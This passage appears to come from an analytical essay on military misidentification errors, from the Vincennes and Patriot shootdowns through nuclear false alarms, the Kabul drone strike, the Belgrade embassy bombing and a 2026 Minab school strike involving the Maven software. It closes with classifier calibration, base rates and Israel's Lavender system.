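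*The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a short history by the director of the Navy's history office, gives another explanation for the reported descent. The Vincennes first tracked the airliner as number 4474, and the system then switched it to 4131. Cox writes that the computer gave the old number to a US Navy jet descending towards its carrier, and that the captain asked about 4474 and received a true report about the wrong aircraft. Fogarty's opinions don't mention this. He ruled out two aircraft sharing the number 4131, but the captain could still have asked about the old number, and Fogarty's timeline has an operator briefly selecting a track 4474 that was 110 miles away and flying at 448 knots. If Cox is right, the reported descent was also partly an interface error.

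A glance at the right display would have exposed the mistaken report of a descent. The four large screens in front of Captain Will Rogers could not show altitude. The smaller readouts could, but Rogers left those to operators he considered better trained to read them. His chief adviser on air threats had a readout directly in front of him but did not check it. The adviser testified that data "doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he knew to be reliable. Three others supported the report, though Crowe noted that they may not have done so independently.

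Crootof calls automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence, a primary cause of the shootdown. In the final minute, nearly the opposite happened, because Aegis had the correct altitude and the officers believed a colleague instead. Fogarty thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the system's data alone. The captain of another ship did show some undue faith in Aegis. Commander David Carlson of the frigate USS Sides watched the contact climb and judged it to be an airliner, but according to Cox, he kept this to himself because he assumed that the Vincennes had a better picture.

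Much of the remaining evidence was weak. The airliner did not answer radio warnings, but its pilot was busy with the climb and with air traffic control, and the warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were meant for. The ship detected no fighter radar. Rogers reasoned that an F-14 could fly with its radar off, while Carlson took the lack of radar signals as a sign that the aircraft was harmless. An officer on the Vincennes called out that the aircraft might be a commercial flight, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him.

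The crews' experience also gave the misleading impression that airliners were rare. In the month before, American ships in the Gulf had challenged aircraft 150 times. Of these challenges, 125 were to Iranian military planes and only two were to airliners. But at least 1,775 commercial flights passed through one regional control centre in a single week.

The reviewing officers disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Crowe argued that without the F-14 label the aircraft would still have been "unidentified assumed hostile", and that Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last report of a descent might have been decisive. Crowe told reporters that Rogers never received the clear evidence he needed that the aircraft had not come to join the fight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing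 Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*. That fairly describes the rule Rogers was following, under which missing information counts against the aircraft. A reliable report that the aircraft was climbing might have given him that evidence.

Rogers had less than four minutes between learning of the contact and deciding whether to fire, and he was fighting boats throughout. Some other officers thought he was to blame for being in that position. Cox notes that the Vincennes had pursued the boats into Iranian waters, against standing orders, after one of them fired near its helicopter. Fogarty recommended that the Navy consider showing altitude on the large screens and making the IFF range setting follow the selected track automatically.

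### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Fifteen years later, during the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot crews trusted a machine that really was wrong and destroyed two friendly aircraft. On the night of 22 March they shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April, according to The Register (2004), two Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed Lieutenant Nathan White, who was flying back to his carrier.

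The best public account of the Tornado's loss is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry. The Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared showing an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The computer had tracked a real object and measured its flight, but its rules for recognising such missiles covered many types from around the world, and the Tornado fitted them as it started its descent. The inquiry thought the rules should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

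An IFF reply would have prevented the classification. The battery interrogated the aircraft in Mode 4, the encrypted military mode, and got no reply. The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure, which the cockpit instruments may not have shown. The crew could have followed the procedure for a transponder failure only if they knew about it. All coalition aircraft also used the unencrypted Mode 1, but this battery had not loaded the codes. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so it relied on a radio relay with a neighbouring battery and had only a partial picture of the air traffic.

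The crew had about one minute to decide. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had focused their training on generic threats rather than false alarms. The shootdown therefore involved a failed transponder, an interface error in the classification rules and a crew that accepted the label. US Central Command gave more prominence to the transponder. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports its finding that the crew had fired within their rules and in what they saw as self-defence.

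Less is public about the F/A-18. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review for the Army Research Laboratory, says the system classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. Earlier tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked. The designers did not fully fix this problem, and operators' training did not cover it. Hawley cautions against putting too much blame on the crews, who did what the Army had taught them. A 2003 Army briefing, reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), had also pointed to training. It said that officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills for keeping track of aircraft.

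The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defense secretary, found that the operating procedure for the Patriot air defense system in Iraq was "largely automatic". That suits a heavy missile attack, when people can't keep up. But in Iraq, Patriot faced only nine ballistic missiles, while allied aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. The board also said that Mode 4, which is used to identify friendly aircraft, had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises.

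Together, those two facts make silence poor evidence of an enemy. Suppose that one friendly aircraft in a hundred does not answer (an invented rate) and that no enemy missile ever does. There would then be about 40 silent friendly aircraft for every enemy missile. The flight profile would have to distinguish the aircraft from the missile, and in the Tornado's case the rules for reading that profile were too broad.

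Patriot's friendly-fire rate also looks very different depending on whether it is measured per engagement or per sortie. Two of the 11 American engagements hit friendly aircraft. That rate, 18 percent, is the one that matters to a commander deciding whether to believe a "hostile" label, and Hawley calls it unacceptable. A pilot wondering whether to take off would care more about the rate per sortie, which was about one loss in 20,000 across 41,000 sorties. There is a trade-off, because the crews also engaged all nine ballistic missiles, none of which did any damage, and an operator who stopped to question every track might have let one through.

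The board wanted operators to have more oversight and control, but this would help only if they had something to check the system's label against. A crew with the same screen and the same missing codes could take longer to decide and still be wrong. The British inquiry more usefully concluded that a wider view of the air traffic would probably have helped the crew recognise the Tornado as friendly, even without a working transponder. Misidentification also endangered the Patriot crews. In a third incident, an American aircrew mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site and fired on it.

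### Checking a nuclear warning

Officers who watch for nuclear attack have several times faced a screen that was wrong, and they managed to check it.

| Date | What the screens showed | Where the fault was | What people checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979 | A large Soviet missile attack on the United States | Test data had got into the live warning computers | The radar and satellite stations |
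| 3 and 6 June 1980 | Soviet missiles, in numbers that kept changing | A failed chip in a communications device | The sensors and other command posts |
| 26 September 1983 | Five American missiles flying towards the Soviet Union | Satellites had taken sunlight on high clouds for rocket exhaust | Whether the attack made sense, then ground radar |

In 1979 and 1980 the sensors were working properly, but false information entered between them and the screens. Officers at the American warning centre in Colorado could therefore establish that the warnings were false by contacting the sensor stations, which had detected nothing. The 1980 fault was also apparent from the displays. It put stray digits into messages that should have reported zero missiles, so the count changed erratically and different command posts saw different attacks. Even so, bomber crews started their engines before the check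 was complete.

Checking the satellite's data would not have exposed the false alarm of 1983, because the satellite itself had made the error and its data showed the same launches. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet duty officer, still reported the warning as a false alarm. Most of the story comes from his own later account. He said he reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and he distrusted the system, which was still new, but he had been far from certain. The ground radars detected nothing in the minutes that followed.

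American planners address this problem with a rule called dual phenomenology. Before they treat an attack warning as confirmed, they want it from two kinds of sensor that rely on different physical effects. Satellites detect the heat of a rocket's exhaust, and ground radars detect radio echoes from the missile. Sunlit clouds can fool an infrared detector, but they don't produce the echo of an approaching missile. Radar can be fooled too. In October 1960 a new radar in Greenland reported a massive attack after its pulses bounced off the rising moon, which has no rocket exhaust for a satellite to detect. Two satellites of the same design would offer much less protection because the same sunlight could deceive both, so their errors would not be independent, as the arithmetic of repeated checks requires.

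Confirming a launch with a second, separate sensor takes time. A satellite can detect a launch within a minute or so, but a radar can't detect the missile until it rises above the radar's horizon. A land-based missile from the other side of the world takes about half an hour to arrive, which leaves time for a second sensor to confirm the launch, but a missile from a submarine near the coast may leave hardly any. The data from the two sensors also have to stay separate all the way to the screen. In 1979 the false data entered the computers that processed the warnings, so two accurate sensors would not have helped an officer who saw only the display.

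The nuclear officers faced different circumstances from Rogers, so the comparison does not show that they were simply more careful. They had strong reason to think that an attack out of nowhere was unlikely, whereas he had warnings of one that weekend and was already in a battle. Petrov's job was to report, and others would have had to decide on any retaliation. Rogers had to decide himself, and believed he might lose his ship if he waited. The comparison does suggest that a commander can check under pressure if somebody has set up a second source of information in advance and he knows whom to call.

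### Kabul, 29 August 2021

The American team that killed ten civilians in Kabul had far more time to decide than Rogers or the Patriot crews. Three days before the strike, a suicide bomber at the airport had killed 13 American service members and many Afghans. The military expected another attack, and its drones followed a white Toyota for about eight hours. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, was an aid worker for an American organisation who spent the day running errands and giving colleagues lifts.

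The cameras seem to have worked well. They showed men loading heavy containers into the car. The team thought the containers held explosives, but they held water. The car had also stopped near a building that the military associated with Islamic State. Each sighting fitted an aid worker's day about as well as a bomber's, so, like the dawn prayers in Uruzgan, it was hardly evidence.

Long observation can strengthen a false belief. A team that already suspects the driver will tend to find each new sighting slightly incriminating. If it lets each of ten neutral sightings raise its odds that he is a threat by half, the odds end up almost 58 times as high (1.5 to the tenth power), although the team has learned nothing. Eight hours of video supplies many such sightings. More drones don't help much, because a second camera overhead cannot see inside a container any better than the first. A phone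 call to the aid organisation would have provided a different kind of evidence, but the team didn't know that Ahmadi worked there.

Crootof attributes the error to confirmation bias, the habit of reading ambiguous information as support for what one already believes. The Air Force inspector general found that the video showed a child at the scene about two minutes before the strike. He added that the child was easy to miss unless one was looking for it, and the team was looking for a bomb. Officials at first said a second explosion showed the car had contained explosives, but the military later thought a propane tank was the more likely cause.

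### How often misidentification is to blame

Vincennes and Kabul are famous because they were terrible, so they are little help in judging how common such errors are. Crootof gives a more useful figure, quoting experts who studied more than 2,000 incidents and found that "half of all civilian harm incidents" in Afghanistan came from misidentification. Her article doesn't name the experts, but the figure probably comes from Larry Lewis, an analyst at the Center for Naval Analyses who spent years studying civilian casualties in Afghanistan for the US military. Lewis had also briefed the Defense Science Board on Patriot's performance in Iraq, according to the board's list of briefings.

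The finding is that about half of the incidents in which civilians were harmed began with someone misidentifying the target. The rest presumably include cases where the attackers identified the target correctly but civilians were too close to it. This is strong evidence that verification deserves at least as much attention as smaller bombs or better aim, since precision doesn't help when the target is misidentified.

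This figure does not mean that about half of all identifications were wrong. Calculating the error rate would require knowing how many attacks harmed no civilians, since a thousand misidentifications would be one in ten among 10,000 attacks but one in a hundred among 100,000. The figure also does not show how much cameras, displays and people each contributed to the errors. It excludes incidents that nobody reported, and misidentification may be more common among those because an attacker who believes he has killed a fighter has little reason to record a civilian death.

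Crootof adds that as special operations missions harmed fewer civilians, more of them succeeded. Better identification could explain both trends, but so could more experienced units or easier missions.

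## Target databases: Belgrade 1999 and Minab 2026

The crews in the Gulf, Iraq and Kabul misjudged something that was moving. To attack a building, a commander normally relies on a target database, which lists sites with their positions and functions. Such an attack can go wrong even if no one misreads a screen. In 1999 the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because an intelligence officer had miscalculated the position of a different building. In 2026 the United States hit a primary school in Iran that its records still described as a naval facility. The planners in 1999 had no artificial intelligence and those in 2026 used a good deal of it, so the two cases give some idea of which parts of the problem are new.

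### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade

Shortly before midnight on 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American B-2 bomber dropped five satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. According to *CIA Picked One NATO Target, Led To Embassy Hit* (Zakaria, 1999), the intended target was the headquarters of the Yugoslav Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, about 300 yards away. It was the only target the CIA nominated in the eleven-week campaign.

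The American explanation comes mainly from two officials. Under Secretary of State Pickering presented it to the Chinese government in June (*Pickering on Embassy Bombing*, 1999), and CIA Director Tenet gave Congress his version in July (*DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing*, 1999).

According to the official account, the CIA had the directorate's street address in New Belgrade, but the bombs needed coordinates. An intelligence officer looked for the address on three maps, two local ones from 1989 and 1996 and an American government map from 1997. None marked the directorate, so the officer compared the numbering on nearby streets and estimated where the building was. Soldiers learn methods like this to find their way, and such methods usually get a person to the right neighbourhood. The officer's estimate fell on the embassy, and the bombs hit those coordinates accurately.

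Before the strike, staff searched the databases for anything off limits near the chosen point, such as an embassy or a hospital. The databases still listed the Chinese embassy at its old address across the river, which it had left in 1996. American diplomats had visited the new building, but nobody had given its address to the people who maintained the targeting files. The satellite pictures showed no flag or other marking to identify the building as an embassy.

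The search found no embassy, but it would have returned the same result whether or not one was there. The result was therefore not evidence (in Bayes' rule, its likelihood ratio was 1). Several databases repeated the old address, so checking more of them added no evidence either.

Before the strike, one analyst suspected that the chosen building was not the directorate's headquarters and told others working on the target. The CIA's inspector general later found that his concerns had gone unheeded, the New York Times reported in June 1999. The analyst had not suggested that the building was an embassy, which may have made his concerns seem less urgent. Tenet told Congress that the CIA had no targeting guidelines for its officers and no institutional process to make sure they used every resource they had to check the choice of target. Without such a process, the analyst had to persuade people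 one at a time to delay the strike.

Tenet also refused to blame stretched resources or time pressure. The figures support him, since his agency proposed only one target in eleven weeks. John Hamre, the deputy defense secretary, promised at the same hearing that targeting procedures would change.

Many Chinese officials suspected that NATO had hit the embassy deliberately. Tenet insisted that "no one knowingly targeted the Chinese Embassy" (Los Angeles Times, *CIA's One Choice of Target in War Led to Embassy Blast*, 1999). If the suspicion were right, the Belgrade bombing would not be evidence about database errors. The official account comes from the agency that made the mistake, and a blunder was easier to admit than an attack on a diplomatic mission. But the account is specific and embarrassing, and it describes an ordinary clerical failure. The comparison with Minab assumes that it is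 broadly true.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. Weapons analysts who examined fragments from the site identified an American Tomahawk cruise missile, which Iran does not have, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. President Trump has suggested that Iran was to blame.

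The Pentagon has not published its investigation. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command (Centcom), which was responsible for the strikes, appointed an Air Force general from outside the command to lead it. Bloomberg News has twice described the findings, citing anonymous sources. The Los Angeles Times carried its reports as *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) in June and *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) in September. The general submitted his report in April, and officials said in September that it had been all but complete for several months.

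In October, The Straits Times carried another Bloomberg story, *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, which said senior officials wanted to delay publication until after the elections at the earliest. The Pentagon does not seem to have released the report since the vote. Both houses of Congress have drafted provisions that would force the Pentagon to hand it over. Until it does, the public evidence on Minab is much weaker than the evidence on the Vincennes, whose recordings investigators could replay.

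Reported death tolls differ. In March, Turse's *Pentagon Report* (2026) put the number of dead at 175 or more, while ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026) gave 168 students and 14 teachers. In June, Bloomberg reported nearly 200 dead, including an estimated 120 children. In September, it reported more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children.

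The Tehran Times article *Do not forget Minab* gives 168 as the total death toll for students, staff and relatives, so ARY News may have mistaken this total for the number of students. The same article cites a later count by the Minab prosecutor of 156 dead, including 120 students. The more recent counts are therefore fairly close. Officials cited by Bloomberg say two Tomahawks struck the building and its grounds, while the Tehran Times says at least three missiles did.

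The school stood on land that had once been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the elite branch of Iran's armed forces. Builders added a barrier and a separate entrance for the school in 2016, according to the New York Times, as relayed by ARY News. Commercial satellite pictures suggest the work was finished by 2017. A picture from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch, rows for assembly and play markings on the ground.

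An American intelligence analyst examining possible targets in Iran noticed the changes and made a note of them in 2019. The note was in a digital tool that was not linked to the official targeting database, and nobody passed it on to commanders. The New York Times had earlier reported that an analyst thought the building looked like a school and told one other person. Others reviewed the building several more times in the years after 2019, but they did not update the database either.

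Targeting officials were also using imagery that nobody had updated for seven years, according to the New York Times. The age of the imagery probably does not fully explain the mistake. Pictures from about 2019 would have shown signs of a school, because the walls had been built and the playground painted by then. The people using them either did not look closely or already had the label "naval facility" in mind, much as the drone team in Kabul watched an aid worker load containers and mistook him for a bomber.

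### An old database and its late replacement

The label came from the Defense Intelligence Agency's Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which dates from the 1980s and often depends on people typing in information. In 2020 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, said that MIDB had "long-standing deficiencies" and could not meet current needs. The Pentagon is replacing it with the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System (MARS), which is meant to automate more of the work. Both systems are now running, but the changeover is years late. Pentagon targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, still treats MIDB as the authoritative source.

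According to that doctrine, MIDB is the national database for all target lists and all no-strike lists, which name places that forces must not attack. A single error in it can therefore affect both lists. If an analyst has recorded a school as a naval facility, the school will appear on the target list and presumably be missing from the no-strike list, and a planner who consults both may wrongly feel that he has checked the site twice. The embassy search in Belgrade had a similar weakness, although the mistakes about the target and the embassy had separate origins.

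Stale entries are common because updating them takes a lot of work, and intelligence staff concentrate on the countries they expect to fight in. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that some of the targeting data for Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old. Staff worked double shifts and weekends to update it by hand. From 2017, as relations with North Korea deteriorated, the agencies began updating several thousand outdated targets there. Even with new satellite pictures, they took more than a year to update the critical information.

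Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, was the founding director of Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for bringing AI into intelligence work. He thinks the shortage of people is long-standing. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, he called targeting a moribund career field that had withered during two decades of counterterrorism. He also said a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

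A working link between the analyst's tool and MIDB would have given the 2019 remark a better chance of being read. At least two systems in which analysts comment on imagery have historically lacked such a link. But the missing link explains only why this one remark got lost, not why later reviewers who were looking at the building didn't change the entry. To prevent that, someone has to be responsible for the entry and for resolving doubts about it. In 1999, Tenet described much the same gap at the CIA.

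### More than a thousand targets in a day

The school was a deliberate target, which should have meant more checking than in Uruzgan or on the Vincennes. But in late February the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming opening assault, and American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Officials told Bloomberg that the order shortened the time for finalising targets. According to an explainer in The New Indian Express, staff had only days to assess and approve the list after negotiations with Iran collapsed.

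Under American doctrine, a commander with a target list may order an additional step, target vetting, to check the accuracy of the intelligence behind each target. Officials review new imagery and any disagreement about what the site is. Vetting is not required, but one former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg it would be "unthinkable" to omit it for the opening day of a campaign. Centcom vetted targets before the war, but The Decoder says it remains unclear whether the command used this formal process.

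If Centcom skipped the step, a commander could fix the fault by making the step compulsory. If Centcom carried it out and the school still passed as a target, the reviewers must have missed both the 2019 remark and the visible playground, and they would probably have missed them even if the step had been compulsory.

Other reviewers seem to have had little chance of catching the error. Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders all handle a target on its way to approval, and officials say that confidence in the site's military classification stayed high throughout. Military experts told Albergotti, Semafor's technology editor, that anyone who had recognised the site as a school would have taken it off the list (*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, 2026). But a lawyer who reads that a building belongs to the Revolutionary Guard's navy will reasonably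 conclude that it is a lawful target. However many people approve the file, they all rely on the same piece of evidence, as in the invented target list where two checks relied on the same database.

After the Kabul strike of 2021, the Biden administration built up civilian-harm teams at the Pentagon to map where civilians live and work, assess whether they are likely to be present and suggest less dangerous ways to attack. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut these teams by roughly 90 percent, to fewer than 20 people, and Centcom's went from ten members to one. The Centcom team did not review the Minab site. Officials attributed the lack of a review partly to the cuts and partly to a decision to leave the team out of planning. Such reviews were not mandatory but had become routine.

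The officials cited by Bloomberg could not say whether a team would have exposed the error. A team could well have found a school that operated openly if it had mapped the neighbourhood from recent pictures and local sources, but it would have repeated the error if it had only read the MIDB entry.

The workload alone would have been too much for one reviewer. If checking one site properly takes ten minutes, which is an invented and rather generous figure, then 1,000 sites take about 167 hours. That is about two working days for ten people, or about four working weeks for one.

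Still, the entry had been wrong for most of a decade, and analysts had reviewed the building several times without wartime pressure. Haste only removed the last chance to find the mistake. Striking so many targets at once also removed the chance to learn from the first bad result. In a campaign of several weeks, planners who discover they have hit a school can stop and recheck every other old entry. Some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States was responsible for Minab, but more than 1,000 targets had been struck by the end of the first day.

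### What Maven does and what people expected of it

This process centred on the Maven Smart System, software made by the American company Palantir. It combines more than 150 kinds of data into a single picture for commanders, and people use it for tasks ranging from choosing targets to directing forces. Albergotti says Maven can suggest targets and help staff rank the options for striking them by fuel and munitions. He says it also takes in material from large language models such as Anthropic's Claude, which scans and summarises documents.

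Maven is a decision-support system, and Cooper and the press accounts say people still made the final decision. In earlier conflicts, staff took hours to prepare a list of proposed targets and match it to the aims of an operation. Before the attack on Iran, Maven reduced much of this work to several minutes.

Staff entered the Minab site into Maven with its wrong classification, along with other potential targets, and it was among those recommended for the first day. Bloomberg's account does not make clear whether the software ranked the site highly or people picked it with the software's help. The Decoder, citing earlier reports, says that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, which is hard to reconcile with Albergotti's more modest description of a tool for summarising documents. Either way, the site had been in the American files for years, so no program needed to discover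 it.

People disagree about AI's part in the strike. Albergotti reported in March that former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign blamed humans. They said analysts had failed to recognise changes in satellite imagery, and had either missed public information about the school or not added it to the database. He added that the military mostly used AI to identify unknown or moving targets, whereas this compound was fixed and already on a list.

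In September, officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation told Bloomberg that some Centcom personnel had relied too much on Maven's AI. They had expected it to flag stale information or inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target, though it is not clear why they expected this. Palantir said that it was not responsible for the data or for finding faults in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software had failed. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government had primary responsibility for the quality of the data, but said that users often come to understand such tools differently from what the contract says.

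These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. Albergotti's sources explain how the wrong entry arose, and Bloomberg's officials explain why nobody caught it in February 2026, so they can both be right. Palantir's statement is about what it had agreed to supply, and could be accurate even if Centcom's staff understood the agreement differently. The company has an interest in the answer, but so do Centcom officials, who might prefer to share the blame with a contractor.

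According to the public record, the error was in the database before Maven received it, and nobody has produced evidence that an AI misread a picture of the school or decided to attack it. But Albergotti's headline goes too far if it means that the software made no difference, because people who wrongly believe that a machine checks for stale entries have a reason to stop checking for them.

Some people at Centcom apparently treated the absence of a warning as reassurance, which is not quite ordinary automation bias. A missing warning is evidence only if the system would probably have given one had something been wrong. The quiet on North Vietnamese radio in the Gulf of Tonkin met that condition. If Maven had no function for detecting stale entries, the lack of a warning about Minab was worthless as evidence, as the embassy search had been in Belgrade.

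Nobody has said publicly how many people held this belief, or whether any of them skipped a check because of it. They might have skipped it anyway, given the same deadline and number of staff.

### Would an automated check have caught it?

Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake. He writes that a deeper look at the satellite pictures or "simply, an internet search" could have prevented the strike, and notes that Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. Some of the targeting experts in Bloomberg's June report are hopeful but more cautious, suggesting that an automated comparison with public sites such as Google Maps might flag an anomaly for a person to review.

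The information was available, but to find it by comparing pictures, a program would have needed one from before 2016, ideally from the time when analysts first classified the compound. The barrier and the entrance date from 2016, and the work seems to have been complete by 2017. Pictures from 2019 and February 2026 would both have shown a walled-off school, so comparing them would have revealed no relevant change. A program trained to recognise playgrounds could have worked from a single picture, though military bases have sports pitches too.

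Public listings are better evidence of what a building is for, because they name it, but they are less precise about location. The school shared a boundary with a real base, so the listing would have had to put it on the correct side of the wall, and a program would have had to match that point to the right entry in MIDB. Iran or any other state could also plant false listings around real bases once it knew that planners consulted them. This is a reason to send flagged sites to a person instead of deleting them automatically.

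Reviewing only the flagged targets would take much less time than inspecting all of them. If the program flagged one target in ten, again an invented rate, reviewers would have 100 sites to check. At half an hour each, that would take 50 hours. A team of ten could finish in an afternoon, and even Centcom's one remaining specialist could do it in little more than a week. So automation could have made a real check possible in the time available, if somebody had set it up before the order came.

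Military experts told Albergotti it was unclear whether anyone had requested a computer comparison for Minab, but his description of normal practice suggests that nobody had. Human reviewers look over the targets in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike and refer a site for comparison only if they notice an anomaly. The program therefore can't find problems at sites that no reviewer found suspicious. Since the strike, Palantir has added a function for rechecking the intelligence behind targets, which suggests that the earlier version did not do this, or did not do it well enough.

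A further difficulty is that a person had already caught the change. The analyst's remark in 2019 was the kind of warning that an automated comparison is supposed to produce, but it failed because it went into a system that the targeting staff did not read. An automated warning in the same system would also have been lost.

A check that matched targets against public listings would probably have flagged the school, if it had covered the whole list and gone back far enough. It is much less certain that the flag would have led to the school's removal from the list, which would have required someone with the time to read the flag, the authority to hold the target, and enough doubt about MIDB to trust a business directory over it. Albergotti does not report testing such a check on sites whose status is already known.

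Comparing pictures would probably not have helped much in Belgrade, because the embassy looked like an office block and had no visible flag. Matching the coordinates against a current list of embassies would have caught the mistake at once. That needed no AI, and a telephone call to a diplomat who had visited the embassy would also have worked. But nobody preparing an attack on an arms agency had a reason to ask where the Chinese embassy was. The best argument for an automatic check is that it covers every site on the list, including those nobody suspects.

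### The same failure with and without AI

| | Belgrade, 1999 | Minab, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What was wrong | The position of the intended target | The function of the building |
| How long the records had been out of date | About three years, for the embassy's address | About nine years |
| Who in the US government knew better | Diplomats who had visited the embassy | An imagery analyst, from 2019 |
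| What became of the doubt | Colleagues heard it and went ahead | It stayed in an unconnected tool |
| Pace | One CIA target in eleven weeks | More than 1,000 targets in 24 hours |
| Software | Databases and maps | Databases and Maven |

The first four rows describe basically the same failure. Government staff had the correct information, the targeting database did not, and each later reviewer relied on the database. This happened in 1999 without AI, so AI cannot be a necessary cause. A ban on Maven would have left the wrong entry in MIDB, and the school could still have been on the target list for a slower campaign.

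Minab adds two problems that Belgrade did not have, and they need separate remedies. One is speed. Maven cut the time needed to prepare target lists from hours to minutes, but the checking of those lists did not improve comparably. In principle, planners could have spent the hours they saved looking at recent pictures of the oldest entries. Instead, they used them to add more targets because the administration demanded an overwhelming first day. That was a human decision, which the software made practicable.

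The other problem is misplaced trust, which more time would not necessarily fix. A reviewer who thinks Maven has already checked for stale entries will not look for them, even if he has time. The officers who searched for an embassy in 1999 at least knew that somebody had to maintain the file they were using. Maven put the same kind of file behind a modern display with more than a hundred other inputs, and some users assumed that it was checking them. A UN fact-finding mission has found reasonable grounds to call the strike a war crime, according to a Hindustan Times summary, but the mission could not determine what those users believed. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reports that Pentagon investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike, so their unpublished report may show whether anyone passed over the Minab entry because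 they thought the software had checked it.

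## What machine classification and autonomous weapons change

As far as is publicly known, people supplied the wrong label in Minab and the software passed it on. A classifier is a program that assigns labels itself, such as by sorting vehicles into tanks and tractors or people into combatants and civilians. Its developers collect thousands of examples that people have already labelled, instead of writing rules by hand. They describe each example by its features, such as the brightness of every point in a picture or how often a person changes phones. The program gives each feature a weight, uses the weights to predict an example's label, and adjusts them slightly when the prediction is wrong. After many rounds, its predictions match most of the labels, and the developers can run it on unlabelled cases.

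For each new case, the program combines the weighted features into a score, often between 0 and 1. Somebody sets a threshold, and every case that scores above it receives the label. With a lower threshold, the program labels more of the real targets but also more civilians, and with a higher one it labels fewer of both. Whoever sets the threshold decides how many mistakes of each kind to accept, and a commander who sees only the label won't know what that person decided.

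### What a score of 0.9 means

A score of 0.9 means a 90 percent chance that the label is right only if the classifier is calibrated, so that about 90 percent of the cases it scores at 0.9 belong to the category, about 60 percent of those it scores at 0.6, and so on. Training doesn't guarantee this. A program may rank tanks above tractors quite reliably and still give scores that are all too high. To check the scores, staff need cases with known answers that the program wasn't trained on. They then count how many of the cases scored near 0.9 are tanks. If only 70 in 100 are, a score of 0.9 means a 70 percent chance that the object is a tank.

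A well-calibrated program can lose its calibration when it is used on a new population. Suppose that half of the people in the training examples were combatants and that the scores were accurate for that group. A score of 0.9 then meant odds of 9 to 1, and because the odds started at 1 to 1, the person's features must have had a likelihood ratio of 9. If an army then runs the same program on a population in which one person in 100 is a combatant, the odds start at 1 to 99. A person with the same features still gets a score of 0.9, but multiplying the starting odds by 9 gives odds of 9 to 99, which is a probability of about 8 percent.

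### Rare targets in a large population

Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 people are combatants, and a system correctly flags 90 percent of them but wrongly flags 10 percent of everyone else. It would flag 900 combatants and 9,900 people who are not combatants.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combatants | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Others | 9,900 | 89,100 | 99,000 |
| Total | 10,800 | 89,200 | 100,000 |

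Only 900 of the 10,800 flags, about 8 percent, are right. The developers could still truthfully call the system 90 percent accurate, since it labels 90,000 of the 100,000 people correctly. A program that flagged nobody would be 99 percent accurate by that measure.

For nine flags in ten to be right, the system could wrongly flag no more than 100 of the 99,000 civilians, or about one in 1,000 instead of one in ten. The existing system would also reach that accuracy if other evidence had already narrowed the search to 2,000 people, half of them combatants, because it would then make 900 correct flags and 100 wrong ones. It may therefore be quite useful for checking a list of suspects, even though it wrongly flags too many civilians to be useful for searching a whole population.

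A second check of equal quality would keep 810 of the 900 flagged combatants and 990 of the 9,900 others, so only 45 percent of the remaining flags would be right. Even that would require its errors to be independent of the first system's, which is unlikely if both use the same phone records.

### Lavender

The most detailed public account of such a system in use is +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation that relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said a program called Lavender rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. Its developers had trained it on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The sources said that at its peak it marked 37,000 people as suspected militants.

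According to the sources, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected and found it 90 percent accurate in identifying affiliation with Hamas. After this check, about two weeks into the war, the army allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence. One senior officer said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure it was a man. This would catch a woman flagged by mistake, but it would not show whether a man was a civilian.

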